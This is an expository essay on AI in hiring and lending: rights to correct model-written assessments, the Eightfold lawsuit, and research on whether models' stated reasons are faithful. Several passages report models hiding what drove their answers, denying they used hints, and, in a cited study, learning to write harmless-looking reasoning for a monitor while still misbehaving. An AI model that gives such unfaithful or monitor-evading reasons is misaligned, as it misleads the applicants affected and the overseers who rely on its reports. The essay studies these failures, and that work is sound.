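### Correcting a false sentence

An applicant who sees the writing tool's paragraph may want it changed. Colorado lets people correct factually wrong data used in a decision, but the act does not require an employer to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". This exclusion does little harm to an applicant who was given a score. She cannot demand that the insurer change her 60 to a 72, but if she never had a gap, she can have the dates corrected, and the formula will then give her 72 points.

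With a paragraph, the result depends on where the error is. There are at least three possibilities:

- **The data was wrong.** The insurer's database contains a gap that never existed. The applicant can have it corrected, and under the August draft she could also ask the insurer to repeat the decision process with the right dates. The new paragraph should not mention a gap, although nobody can predict what else it will contain.
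- **The data was right but the model misreported it.** Her CV lists the certificate, and the paragraph describes her as uncertified. There is no input to correct. The sentence is a false statement of fact that the manager used, so the right to correction should cover it. The insurer might reply that the whole paragraph is an evaluation.
- **The model drew an unfair conclusion.** Her cover letter explains that she took the break to care for her father, and the paragraph mentions "an unexplained break" that "raises some questions about commitment". "Unexplained" is false and she can challenge it. The remark about commitment is an opinion, so the insurer can keep it.

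The exclusion matters more for prose than for scores because a single sentence can combine a fact with an opinion. In the remark about the break, the damaging part remains after the insurer deletes "unexplained". The act does not define "protected evaluations", which leaves room for a broad reading. The better reading is that a factual error stays correctable even inside an evaluation. Otherwise an employer could put any factual claim beyond correction by having a model write it into an assessment.

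The August draft contained another rule that could help. If a company did not get data directly from the person and has no documents to support it, the person's own statement is enough to show that the data is wrong. The insurer did not get the word "uncertified" from the applicant, and her CV contradicts it. The department probably wrote this rule with data brokers in mind, but its wording also seems to cover false details generated by a model.

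An applicant can't dispute a sentence written about them without seeing it. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reported that the October draft still treated recommendations, profiles and other inferences as personal data that a company must hand over on request. The Chamber asked the department to require companies to disclose only the categories of underlying data. It argued that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a proprietary model operates, and that disclosure could help fraudsters.

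That argument has some force for scores, because someone who collects many of them can estimate the formula behind them. It is weaker for a paragraph about one person, which reveals little about how a language model works. Under the Chamber's proposal, the applicant might learn that the insurer used her "employment history", which she had supplied herself, and never see the sentence about commitment.

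California gives a clearer right to see the output. Zweifel-Keegan notes that people can ask for the specific output and an explanation of how the system used their information to produce it. The state's rules on automated decisions do not mention correction, although its privacy law has a separate right to correct data. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's written comments are the candidate's personal data, so a model's comments about an applicant should be too. But the court also held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and that candidates cannot use the right to correction to change wrong exam answers. An applicant could probably get a false claim like "uncertified" corrected, but not a harsh opinion.

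### The Eightfold lawsuit

Most applicants outside these places have no general right to see what an employer's software wrote about them. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are trying to establish one under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They filed a proposed class action against Eightfold in California on 20 January 2026, according to FindLaw, and compare the company's match score to a credit report.

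The complaint also alleges that Eightfold describes applicants in words, such as "team player" or "introvert", before any person reviews their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege Eightfold collects data from social media profiles and other online sources.

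The statute defines a consumer report as a communication of information bearing on matters such as a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics. The label "introvert" and a paragraph about commitment both fit that definition at least as well as a number does, so the form of these outputs is not the main obstacle to applying the statute.

The dispute is mainly about who produced the report. The act covers reports from a consumer reporting agency, a business that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. Eightfold argued in its motion to dismiss that it only makes software that employers use internally to analyse information from consumers (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). This defence is stronger if the software analyses only what applicants submitted. If Eightfold adds data from elsewhere, as the plaintiffs allege,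 it looks more like a traditional background-check company.

If the plaintiffs win, an employer would have to give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it. She could then dispute errors. The agency would normally have 30 days to investigate and would have to delete anything it could not verify. This would be a strong remedy for the false statement that she lacks a certificate.

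A claim over the word "introvert" would be much weaker. A federal appeals court held in *Mader v. Experian* (2023) that an error must be "objectively and readily verifiable" before a person can sue a credit reporting agency over it. The applicant can hardly prove that she is outgoing in the way she can prove that she has a certificate. The act also lets agencies withhold "risk scores or predictors" when people ask for their files, and a vendor might argue that a personality description is a predictor of job performance.

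The act also does not require anyone to explain a rejection. The employer's notice must state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The applicant would see the profile without learning how much it affected the decision. If the insurer built and ran the writing tool itself, no outside agency would be involved and the act would probably not apply.

### Whether a model's text can serve as the reasons

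One view is that written reasons are better than codes. A refused applicant learns very little from "Length of credit history", but from a paragraph she can learn which account is too new, how it affected the decision and what she could do about it. A paragraph can also use language she understands, which the court in *Dun & Bradstreet* required. Some people would probably find more mistakes in a paragraph than in two reason codes, because it has more statements to check.

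The opposing view is that a model's own text, however clear, cannot satisfy a duty to give reasons. Regulation B requires a lender to state the factors it actually considered, and the EU court required an explanation of the principles "actually applied". A lender that uses a scorecard can trace each reason code to a number of points, but a language model's explanation may not match the calculation behind the refusal.

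Pasquale and Malgieri develop this objection for public benefits in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*. They imagine an agency that scores disability claims by the words in them and requires 100 points for an award. A claimant might lose 50 points for being able to walk, but only 25 if she needs a walker and can manage just 300 feet. Anyone can follow that rule, but a system trained on past cases might deduct 20 points in some cases and 30 in others, with so many layers of exceptions that nobody could state the reason in words. The agency might then have a language model write an opinion that resembles earlier human decisions and supports the score.

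They argue that such an opinion would mislead the claimant, who would spend her appeal contesting reasons that had not caused the refusal. A more polished opinion would only hide the score's errors and biases better. They also object that models predict words without understanding the situation. This objection matters less, because a skilled lawyer who invented reasons for a score without having seen it would mislead the claimant just as badly.

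The law professor Eugene Volokh proposed testing whether expert judges can tell a program's written reasons from those of human judges. If they cannot, in his view, courts could legitimately use the program's text. Pasquale and Malgieri reply that the law changes, so people would have to keep rechecking the program. They add that judges sometimes change their minds while writing, when they find that a statute does not mean what they had assumed. Software that writes a good defence of the judge's first impression removes that opportunity. The insurer's manager could lose the same opportunity if she decides first and has the model draft the rejection letter.

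Pasquale and Malgieri see a good case for excluding the leading chatbots' output from administrative and judicial decisions altogether, because those chatbots were opaque and possibly biased. They would still let agencies use scores to award benefits quickly, without individual reasons, because nobody needs to contest an award. Of the 1,041,383 US disability claims they cite, 36% succeeded at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 people probably waited for benefits they were due. Regular audits, a public description of the system and human decisions for people who object would replace the individual explanations. Pasquale and Malgieri would never let agencies use automation to refuse a claim that is at least minimally plausible.

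This compromise does not transfer easily to hiring. An agency can award benefits to one person without refusing another, at least within its budget. The insurer cannot limit the tool to favorable decisions, because a manager who chooses eight people for interview also rejects the other thirty-two.

Their objection is also strongest when the model writes its text after the decision. The insurer's manager, however, reads the paragraph before she decides, so it contributes to the result. Giving the applicant that paragraph would be an honest account of what the manager saw, and more useful than a letter drafted later. It would not establish why the model wrote the paragraph, a question researchers have studied by experiment.

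## Whether a model's written reasons explain its decision

A reason for refusing someone is plausible if an informed reader would accept it. It is faithful if it names what produced the decision, and useful for recourse if the person can act on it and get a different result. A reason can have any one of these properties without the others.

Suppose a lender has a language model read each loan application and answer "approve" or "refuse" with a reason. The model refuses one applicant because of "heavy card use". Her application also shows three changes of address in five years, and she wrote her covering statement in an informal style. An analyst runs the application 100 times, then changes one thing at a time and runs each version another 100 times:

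| What the analyst changes | Refusals in 100 runs | Would a loan officer accept it as a reason? | Can the applicant change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | | |
| Card balances lowered | 88 | Yes | Yes |
| Two of the moves removed | 35 | Yes | No |
| Statement rewritten formally | 60 | No | Yes |

"Heavy card use" is a plausible reason but probably not a faithful one, because lowering the applicant's card balances hardly changes the result. Her moves are a faithful reason, but she can't change them. The informal wording also contributed, and she could fix it quickly, but few lenders would mention it in a letter.

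Regulation B and the EU court's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* both require the stated reason to be faithful. Of the three properties, a reader can judge only plausibility from the letter alone.

### Planting a cue

Most research on faithfulness concerns the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In the usual test, researchers take a question and add a cue that should not affect the answer. They compare the model's answers with and without the cue. Where the cue changed the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

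The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describes one version, in which Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct answer in the prompt's examples always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models never mentioned the pattern and instead justified the wrong answer in detail.

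Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the same idea in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They added a hint such as "the answer is C". According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models used a hint but wrote that they had not seen one.

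Reasoning models may still be an improvement on ordinary models. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company. But R1 scored 39% in one study and 59% in the other, so these rates depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) also notes that a comparison that favoured three reasoning models used only one kind of hint.

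Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so these tests may exaggerate the problem. That is a fair point about the reasoning as a whole, since no explanation lists every influence, but it is less reassuring for a refused applicant. If an influence the text left out decided her case, she was given the wrong reason, even if every step in the text played some part.

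Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- Each step matters, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- The answer depends on the reasoning and not on something else in the prompt.
- The text includes every critical cause, though not every calculation.
- The reasoning is sound. They do not insist on this one, because a model may really have reasoned badly.

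A planted cue can reveal a missing cause, but a model that admits to the cue may still leave out others.

Researchers can also edit the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues (2023) deleted steps or added mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", so that step had little effect. This test is also imperfect, because the edited text may be so unlike the model's own writing that this alone changes the answer.

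Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can compare them with the model's own account. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

The main argument for trusting chains of thought is that on hard problems a model needs to write out intermediate steps, so the text is part of the calculation. Barez and colleagues accept this for some tasks and recommend judging each task separately. Assessing one CV probably doesn't require written steps, since models can answer yes or no without them.

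### Group bias that the reasoning leaves out

The early tests already included social bias. Turpin and colleagues found that models often justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype, as Veldanda (2026) notes in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for such omissions automatically, without choosing the factors to test in advance.

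The researchers had a language model read 30 sample applications for each task and suggest factors that might influence the decision. For each factor, it wrote two versions of an application, such as one with a man's name and one with a woman's. They ran both versions through the model they were testing and looked at the pairs in which the decision changed. They reported a factor as an "unverbalized bias" if the changes went in one direction significantly more often than the other and the tested model gave the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of those pairs.

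Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points, and usually without citing sex or race. Across the three tasks, every such sex or race effect favoured women or minorities. The hiring effects are smaller than the 6 to 12 points that Karvonen and Marks found with the same CVs. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this consistent with Karvonen and Marks's finding that written reasoning reduces bias. Other factors also affected decisions. For example, two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than informal ones.

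Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, the finances were identical and only one sentence, about religion, differed. The model rejected one application, citing debt that was too high for the applicant's income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debt.

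Either explanation would seem reasonable on its own. The debt may have mattered in both cases, but it cannot account for the difference between them. The evidence that religion does is the consistent shift across 2,500 applications. This pair alone does not prove it, because the researchers ran each version only once and a model's answers vary.

A model can also mention a factor without admitting that it influenced the decision. In one test related to race, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the factor in 67.5% of its responses and GPT-4.1 in 6%. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes wrote that an applicant's background was irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a denial as a mention, so a biased model could avoid their label by denying the bias every time.

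Their results also give less reason to expect that reasoning training will solve the problem. On the loan task, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many unmentioned biases as an ordinary model from the same family. The method seems reliable when it reports something. When the researchers planted biases to test it, it found 85% of the hidden ones and correctly set aside all those that the model stated openly. But it can only find factors that the first model suggested.

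### Changing a factor and keeping only that factor

A tester can check a reason that the model did give by changing that factor and running the case again. The opposite test keeps the factor and hides the others. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, a study by staff at the bank BNY, define a measure for each:

- The **necessity** of a factor is the share of runs in which changing only that factor changes the output.
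- Its **sufficiency** is the share of runs in which keeping it, while removing the other changeable information, leaves the output the same.

In the main task, models matched 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisers. The models received 18 facts about each client and named three as the main influences on their choice. In the other task, they rated the risk of 100 prompts and named three risk categories as the most important. The study's eight models included GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort.

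The models' rankings of their reasons agreed only partly with the measurements. The average correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.35 for both necessity and sufficiency in the adviser task. In the risk task, it was 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. In about 58% of adviser recommendations, the model left out a fact that scored higher than the weakest fact it cited. The figures were lower for risk ratings, at 26% for necessity and 9% for sufficiency, partly because each prompt contained only three or four risks to choose from.

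The 58% figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers compared the weakest of three cited facts with the strongest of about 15 others, and because each score came from only three runs, some of those others would have scored highly by luck. The three cited facts had an average necessity of 0.58, slightly above the 0.56 average for the three strongest omitted facts. The models' reasons were far better than random guesses, but a lender could not safely list them as the principal reasons in an adverse action notice without checking them.

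As GPT-5.4's reasoning effort increased from none to high, the share of adviser recommendations that omitted a fact with higher sufficiency fell from 76% to 40%, but the order of the cited facts did not improve steadily.

The researchers also found that models gave more repeatable reasons when they had to choose from a fixed list. When the models used their own words, 93% of their top three reasons changed between repeated queries, compared with 24% when they used the list. Much of that difference comes from models rewording the same reasons. Like a lender's reason codes, a fixed list makes reasons easy to compare and test, but it does not make them true.

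Changing one factor at a time can also give the wrong answer about a true reason. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose income is too low and everyone with a recent bankruptcy, and an applicant has both:

| Income | Recent bankruptcy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Yes | Refuse |
| High enough | Yes | Refuse |
| Too low | No | Refuse |
| High enough | No | Approve |

Either the applicant's low income or her bankruptcy is enough to guarantee a refusal, so each factor has a sufficiency of 1. But changing only one of them would not change the decision, so each has a necessity of 0, and a tester who relied on necessity would conclude that neither mattered.

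The tester can find the answer by changing both facts together, but has to know which pair to try. Eighteen facts make 153 pairs and 816 groups of three. A quicker check is to change all of the model's cited facts at once. If the model still refuses, something it did not cite is enough to cause a refusal.

### A correct reason that does not help

Such double causes are common under eligibility rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the US. Its assets are above the $100,000 limit and it owns a home it could live in, and either fact is enough for a refusal. The model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the right regulation. But if the family reduced its assets and applied again, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

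In this study fixed rules made the decision and the language model only wrote the explanation, so Arunkumar could calculate exactly which explanations would help. An explanation has "recourse validity" if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without the person having to ask for something different. If *R*₁, *R*₂, …, *R*ₖ are the separate sets of facts that would each justify the refusal, and *C* is the set of changeable facts in the explanation, the condition is:

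*C* ∩ *R*ᵢ ≠ ∅ for every *i* from 1 to *k*

The explanation must include at least one fact from every independent reason. For the housing family, *R*₁ is the assets and *R*₂ is the home, so an explanation that mentions only the assets fails.

Arunkumar tested 20 models on seven sets of rules. Three covered food assistance, public housing and student aid in the US, and the other four controlled access to computer systems. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several independent reasons, naming just one was almost never enough.

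| Models | Explanations with recourse validity when several reasons could apply |
|---|---|
| Small open models (8 to 21 billion parameters) | 23% to 70% |
| Larger open models (27 to 32 billion) | 44% to 97% |
| Leading commercial models | 92% to 99% |

The commercial models did worse on refusals with four or more independent reasons, averaging 84%. A lender that followed the commentary on Regulation B and gave no more than four reasons could therefore leave out one that would get the applicant refused again on the next application.

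Checking whether an explanation was correct did not reveal this failure, because correctness distinguished helpful explanations from unhelpful ones no better than chance (AUC 0.49). Language models acting as judges also had trouble telling them apart when Arunkumar asked whether the reasons were true, and gave high marks to 84% to 89% of explanations. When he asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the AUC rose to 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna, but only to 0.67 for a weaker judge.

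The most obvious fix, telling three small models to explain exactly what the person should change, made almost no difference. Asking for every rule behind the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models with the most room to improve. The best method was to calculate all the reasons from the rules and give them to the model. With this method, the three small models averaged 95%.

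A model can cite the right facts and still give bad advice. When the three small models proposed specific changes, making exactly those changes reversed the decision only 17% to 21% of the time. Some people cannot change the relevant fact, such as their citizenship. The right explanation for them would be that no change will help, but Arunkumar did not measure whether the models would write this.

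The cases were artificial combinations of facts, so the rates do not predict how often real applicants would get bad advice. The logic applies wherever any one of several reasons would be enough for a refusal. When a language model makes the decision itself, nobody can calculate the full list of reasons from the rules, so the lender would have to estimate it from repeated runs.

### Explanations that differ between groups

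Explanations could also be worse for some groups than for others, even when the decision is the same. Veldanda gave five models 80 scenarios from hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment, each in two versions that differed in the person's demographic details, usually the name. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it.

The two explanations in a pair differed by 30 words on average, but the median difference was 13.5. Veldanda reports the size of each difference as Cohen's *d*, here the average difference divided by its standard deviation. The values were 0.46 for length, 0.68 for tone and 0.81 for hedging (the use of words such as "might" or "unclear"). By the usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

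These figures are not good evidence of bias. Veldanda ignored the direction of each difference, so an explanation that was 20 words longer for a woman and one that was 20 words longer for a man both counted as 20. This makes the average higher than zero whenever any wording changes. Purely random differences that followed a bell curve would give a *d* of about 1.3, higher than any of the reported values.

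The study should have measured the noise floor, which is how much results differ between repeated runs of the same case with no group signal changed. Comparing two names from the same group would also have helped.

The results that keep the direction of each difference are more informative, but weaker. Explanations given to women were 17 words longer than those given to men and contained about one more distinct reason. Muslims received 1.6 fewer distinct reasons than Christians, but that comparison used only eight scenarios. The comparisons by race and age showed no significant difference. Four of the 25 comparisons were significant, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance.

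Veldanda also tried two instructions on the two models with the largest differences. One told the model to ignore personal characteristics, and the other asked for equally detailed and respectful explanations for everyone. Neither significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or hedging. Veldanda suspects the differences come from the models' training. Many of them may instead have been random variation, which no instruction about fairness would remove.

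Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* because they knew the correct explanation in each case. They trained conventional models on credit, employment and education data, and used SHAP to find the three most important factors behind each of 400 unfavourable predictions. Five language models then turned these factors into letters. The researchers compared letters written with protected details such as the person's sex or race, without those details, and with one of them swapped.

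The cheaper models often wrote what the researchers call "plausible falsehoods", giving a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. In the employment data, one to five years' experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 letters. Because more women than men had that much experience, the model got the direction of the most important factor right for 70% of men but only 37% of women.

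Other differences came from the group label itself. In rejection letters to law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones that race and gender had played no part in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate fell to 10%. The statement used part of the letter's 250-word limit. Non-white applicants' letters covered 15% of the less important factors when the prompt included race and 28% when it didn't.

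Tone changed in a similar way. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls about being assigned extra classes, with average tone scores of 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls on a scale from −1 to 1. Relabelling the girls as boys lowered their average score to 0.36.

No single fix removed all of these differences. Withholding protected details mostly removed the differences in tone and coverage, but the false statements remained. It also led GPT-4o-mini to invent more details about women, and the share of values given correctly in women's letters fell from 96% to 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 made so few factual errors that there were no significant differences in accuracy between groups, but they still treated groups differently in other respects. When protected details were withheld from either of these two models, no significant difference between groups remained, although 100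 cases per dataset are too few to rule out small ones.

### Whether people do any better

One objection is that people also invent reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), cited by Barez and colleagues, showed that people often give plausible but wrong explanations of their own choices. A manager who cites a "career gap" when rejecting an applicant may have been influenced by the applicant's accent without knowing it. If the law accepts the manager's reason, it may seem unfair to demand more from a model.

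Barez and colleagues reply that people can be questioned and their accounts compared with documents. They add that developers may train models, even by accident, to hide what drives their answers, and that researchers can inspect a model's calculations in ways that nobody can inspect a person's mind.

Training can teach a model to give misleading reasons. When Baker and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, the models learned to write harmless reasoning while still misbehaving. But employers can also train managers to give safe reasons, and a manager under questioning may rationalise again. Inspecting a model's calculations is mostly a future possibility because, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, the tools do not scale to the leading models.

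A better reason to hold models to a higher standard is that they are easy to test. A lender can have a model reassess an applicant without the gap hundreds of times in an hour, whereas a manager cannot forget the applicant and start afresh. The law does not take human reasons on trust either. *Watson* allowed employees to challenge supervisors' judgments with evidence of unequal results. The comparison with people is therefore a poor argument for accepting models' explanations untested, though it is a good reason not to treat models as uniquely deceptive.

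### What a rule could require

Barez and colleagues propose that anyone who presents a chain of thought as an explanation should also report tests of its faithfulness. Researchers often don't report such tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought relied on it as an account of the model's calculation.

A regulator could require rerun tests for a sample of refusals and for every contested refusal. If the model cited three factors, the lender would run the original application 100 times, then 100 times with each factor changed separately, and 100 times with all three changed together, for a total of 500 runs per case. Three runs per version, as in the study by Pawar and colleagues, would be too few to test one person's refusal, because a factor that changes the decision half the time would show no effect in one case out of eight. With 100 runs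 per version, a rise in approvals from 40 to 64 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

Reruns would show whether the cited factors affected the decision and whether changing them would be enough to change it. They would not reveal an influence that nobody thought to test, so the lender would still need paired tests for race, sex and other protected characteristics.

A stricter rule would allow only verified factors. A scorecard or a set of written rules would make the decision, software would calculate the reasons, and the language model would only put them into plain language. Arunkumar recommends this approach for eligibility decisions. The lender could then check each letter automatically. Van den Bulck and colleagues ran a similar check by having another model extract the claims from each letter and comparing them with the true values. The extraction was fully correct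 for 94 of the 100 letters they checked by hand. The lender would lose any information that the language model might have added to the decision by processing the application, but it could state its reasons truthfully.

The insurer's writing tool cannot meet that rule, because it has no separate calculation to report. A rule could at least require the insurer to link every statement in a paragraph to evidence in the applicant's file. The false claims "uncertified" and "unexplained break" would fail this check. No line in the file supports "questions about commitment", so the insurer would have to present it as an inference from the gap.

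This check catches false statements in an explanation, but not causes that the explanation leaves out. Both of Claude Sonnet 4's explanations in the religion example would pass, since the debt was in both applications.

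## Finding discrimination in a chain of actions

The insurer's hiring agent can turn people away without writing anything about them, and it gives no checkable reason for most of its actions. An auditor therefore has to look for discrimination in what the agent did and whom it affected.

### The choices in one run

Suppose the insurer tells the agent to fill eight interview slots. In a single run, the agent makes at least four kinds of choice that affect who gets a slot:

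- It chooses search terms. A search for "claims handler" misses someone whose last employer called the same job "customer resolution adviser", and that person never hears about the vacancy.
- It chooses whom to ask for more. It emails the applicant with the eighteen-month gap, but not the second applicant with the same gap.
- It chooses what to look up. If it checks one applicant's certificate in a professional register and takes another's on trust, only the first can lose out because the register is out of date.
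- It chooses when to stop. Once it has booked eight interviews, it closes the remaining files, including those of people who are still answering its questions.

New York's impact ratio captures very little of this. It leaves out anyone the search missed, because the city's rules cover only people who applied. Someone whose file closed while she was looking for a document appears as an ordinary rejection.

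The choices also affect one another. A three-day wait for a reply does no harm while six slots are open, but it can end an application when only one is left. If the agent asks women for documents more often, more of them will still be waiting when the slots run out. The stopping rule will then exclude more women, even though it does not use sex as a factor.

People make similar choices with ordinary software. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, divides the agency's work into seven stages. An analyst chooses keywords for each vacancy, a platform searches for matching profiles, and the employer interviews people from a shortlist. The agency does not record who the search excluded, so it cannot tell whether the profiles it gets back are representative of the eligible candidates. Nobody documents the choice of keywords either. A software agent could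 at least store every search automatically.

### How small gaps compound

Suppose there are five steps at which the agent can drop someone: the search, a first reading, a request for documents, a register check and the booking. At each step, it keeps 95% of the people in group A who got that far and 90% of those in group B. The ratio at each step is 90/95, or 0.947, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. If 1,000 people from each group start, the numbers fall as follows:

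| After step | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 900 | 0.947 |
| 2 | 903 | 810 | 0.898 |
| 3 | 857 | 729 | 0.850 |
| 4 | 815 | 656 | 0.806 |
| 5 | 774 | 590 | 0.763 |

Overall, 77.4% of group A and 59.0% of group B get an interview. The ratio of 0.763 fails the four-fifths rule, although no single step comes close to failing it.

The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each step, if each step's rate counts only the people who reached it. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) made a similar point about how qualified people from different groups fare in two stages of hiring, an interview and a job offer. If the first stage favours one group by a factor of 1 + *ε* and the second by 1 + *δ*, the whole process favours it by (1 + *ε*)(1 + *δ*). An employer can also correct a bias at one stage and undo the correction at the other.

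Real gaps are unlikely to stay the same at every step. The members of group B who pass the early steps may be unusually strong candidates, which would narrow the later gaps. The stopping rule could widen those gaps. An auditor therefore cannot measure one step and assume the rest are similar.

Auditing each step separately can also fail for lack of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 95% and 90% at one step, an auditor needs about 430 people from each group at that step. Detecting the overall difference takes only about 100 from each group. An employer with 150 applicants from each group could truthfully report that it found no significant difference at any step.

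Gaps can also cancel each other out. The agent might lose more women than men when it asks for documents, then favour women when it books interviews, so both sexes end up with the same interview rate.

### Which step is the practice

An applicant who sues for disparate impact under Title VII must identify the employment practice that caused it. She will want the court to look at the whole run if the gaps between groups compound from step to step, but at a single step if they cancel out.

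In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a promotion process in which a later step offset a racial gap at an earlier one. A state agency required candidates for supervisor to pass a written test. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54.17%), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (79.54%), a ratio of 0.68 between the pass rates. Four Black employees who had done the job provisionally for almost two years failed the test and sued. More than a year later, and about a month before the trial, the state promoted 11 of the Black candidates who had passed and 35 of the white ones, or 22.9% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white ones. Connecticut argued in its defence that this "bottom line" favoured Black candidates.

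The court ruled against Connecticut by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote that Title VII protects "any individual" from losing opportunities because of race, and that promoting other Black candidates did not help the four who had failed. The state could still defend the test by showing it was related to the job. Justice Powell argued in dissent that the employees had used group figures to prove discrimination, so the state should be able to use them in its defense. In his view, a process that promoted Black candidates at a higher rate could not have a disparate impact on them.

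Under *Teal*, the insurer could not excuse a document request that drove women away by pointing to equal interview rates. This assumes that the request works as a barrier, as the test in *Teal* did. *Appearance Justice and Bottom Line Defense*, a law review note, says Powell suggested that the bottom-line defence would survive where an employer weighs several measures together and none of them alone excludes anyone, and it argues for that exception. An email is clearly a barrier if the file is closed when nobody answers, while a lookup that adds a line to the agent's notes probably isn't. An agent's actions are hard to classify this way because the same action can decide the outcome in one run and have no effect on it in the next.

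*Teal* is much less useful when the gaps compound, because the applicant may find no single step with a gap large enough to challenge. She then needs the 1991 clause that lets a court treat a whole process as one practice. To use it, she must demonstrate that the parts of the process are "not capable of separation for analysis" (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*, 1995).

The applicant could argue that an agent's run fits this exception well. The same model makes every choice after reading everything that has happened so far. The stopping rule harms women only because of the earlier document requests, and it makes those requests more harmful. The list of steps isn't fixed either, since one run may include four lookups and another none. Deleting an email from the record also doesn't show what would have happened without it, because the model would have done something else instead.

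The insurer could answer that a run is easier to separate into steps than a supervisor's judgment. Software can record every search, email and closed file, so an expert can count how many people from each group dropped out at each step. The insurer could also replay a step. Morla and colleagues define the disparity at one component of a system as the change that appears when someone reruns it with only the demographic signal changed. If replaying works, the steps are separable. The same clause also helps the insurer, because an employer that proves a specific practice did not cause the gap does not have to justify that practice as a business necessity.

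The applicant's argument seems stronger when the steps interact. Counting dropouts might attribute the loss to the booking step when an earlier email caused it. A replay measures how the name affects one step after one particular history, and the effect may be different after another. The insurer's argument is stronger for a fixed rule, such as closing every file after three days without a reply, because an expert can assess that rule by itself. An insurer that deleted its traces would struggle to argue that the steps are separable.

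An applicant can challenge both the three-day rule under *Teal* and the whole run under the clause in the same suit. But employers may be less willing to look for these gaps in advance. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the Justice Department's opinion against disparate impact liability has complicated employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for disparate impact.

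### What AgentFairBench tested

Morla and colleagues designed AgentFairBench to measure bias in a model's decisions instead of its answers to questions about social groups. They wrote artificial profiles without demographic details and made six copies of each, giving each copy a name typical of a different group: white, Black and Hispanic men and women. This is a paired test with six versions of each case instead of two.

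The profiles covered three kinds of decision. In hiring, the model decided whether to advance the candidate and gave a score from 0 to 100. In lending, it approved or refused the loan and chose one of five interest rate tiers. In medical triage, it decided whether to escalate the case and rated its urgency from 1 to 5.

The models made these decisions under five conditions. In the first four, they decided immediately, reasoned step by step first, acted out a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or could request one more piece of information. The fifth was a control with a longer prompt but no request to reason, which showed whether prompt length alone mattered.

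The researchers tested Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026. Only Haiku and Llama have reported results in all three domains. They measured the noise floor by submitting each case at least twice without changes.

### Why six groups look unequal by chance

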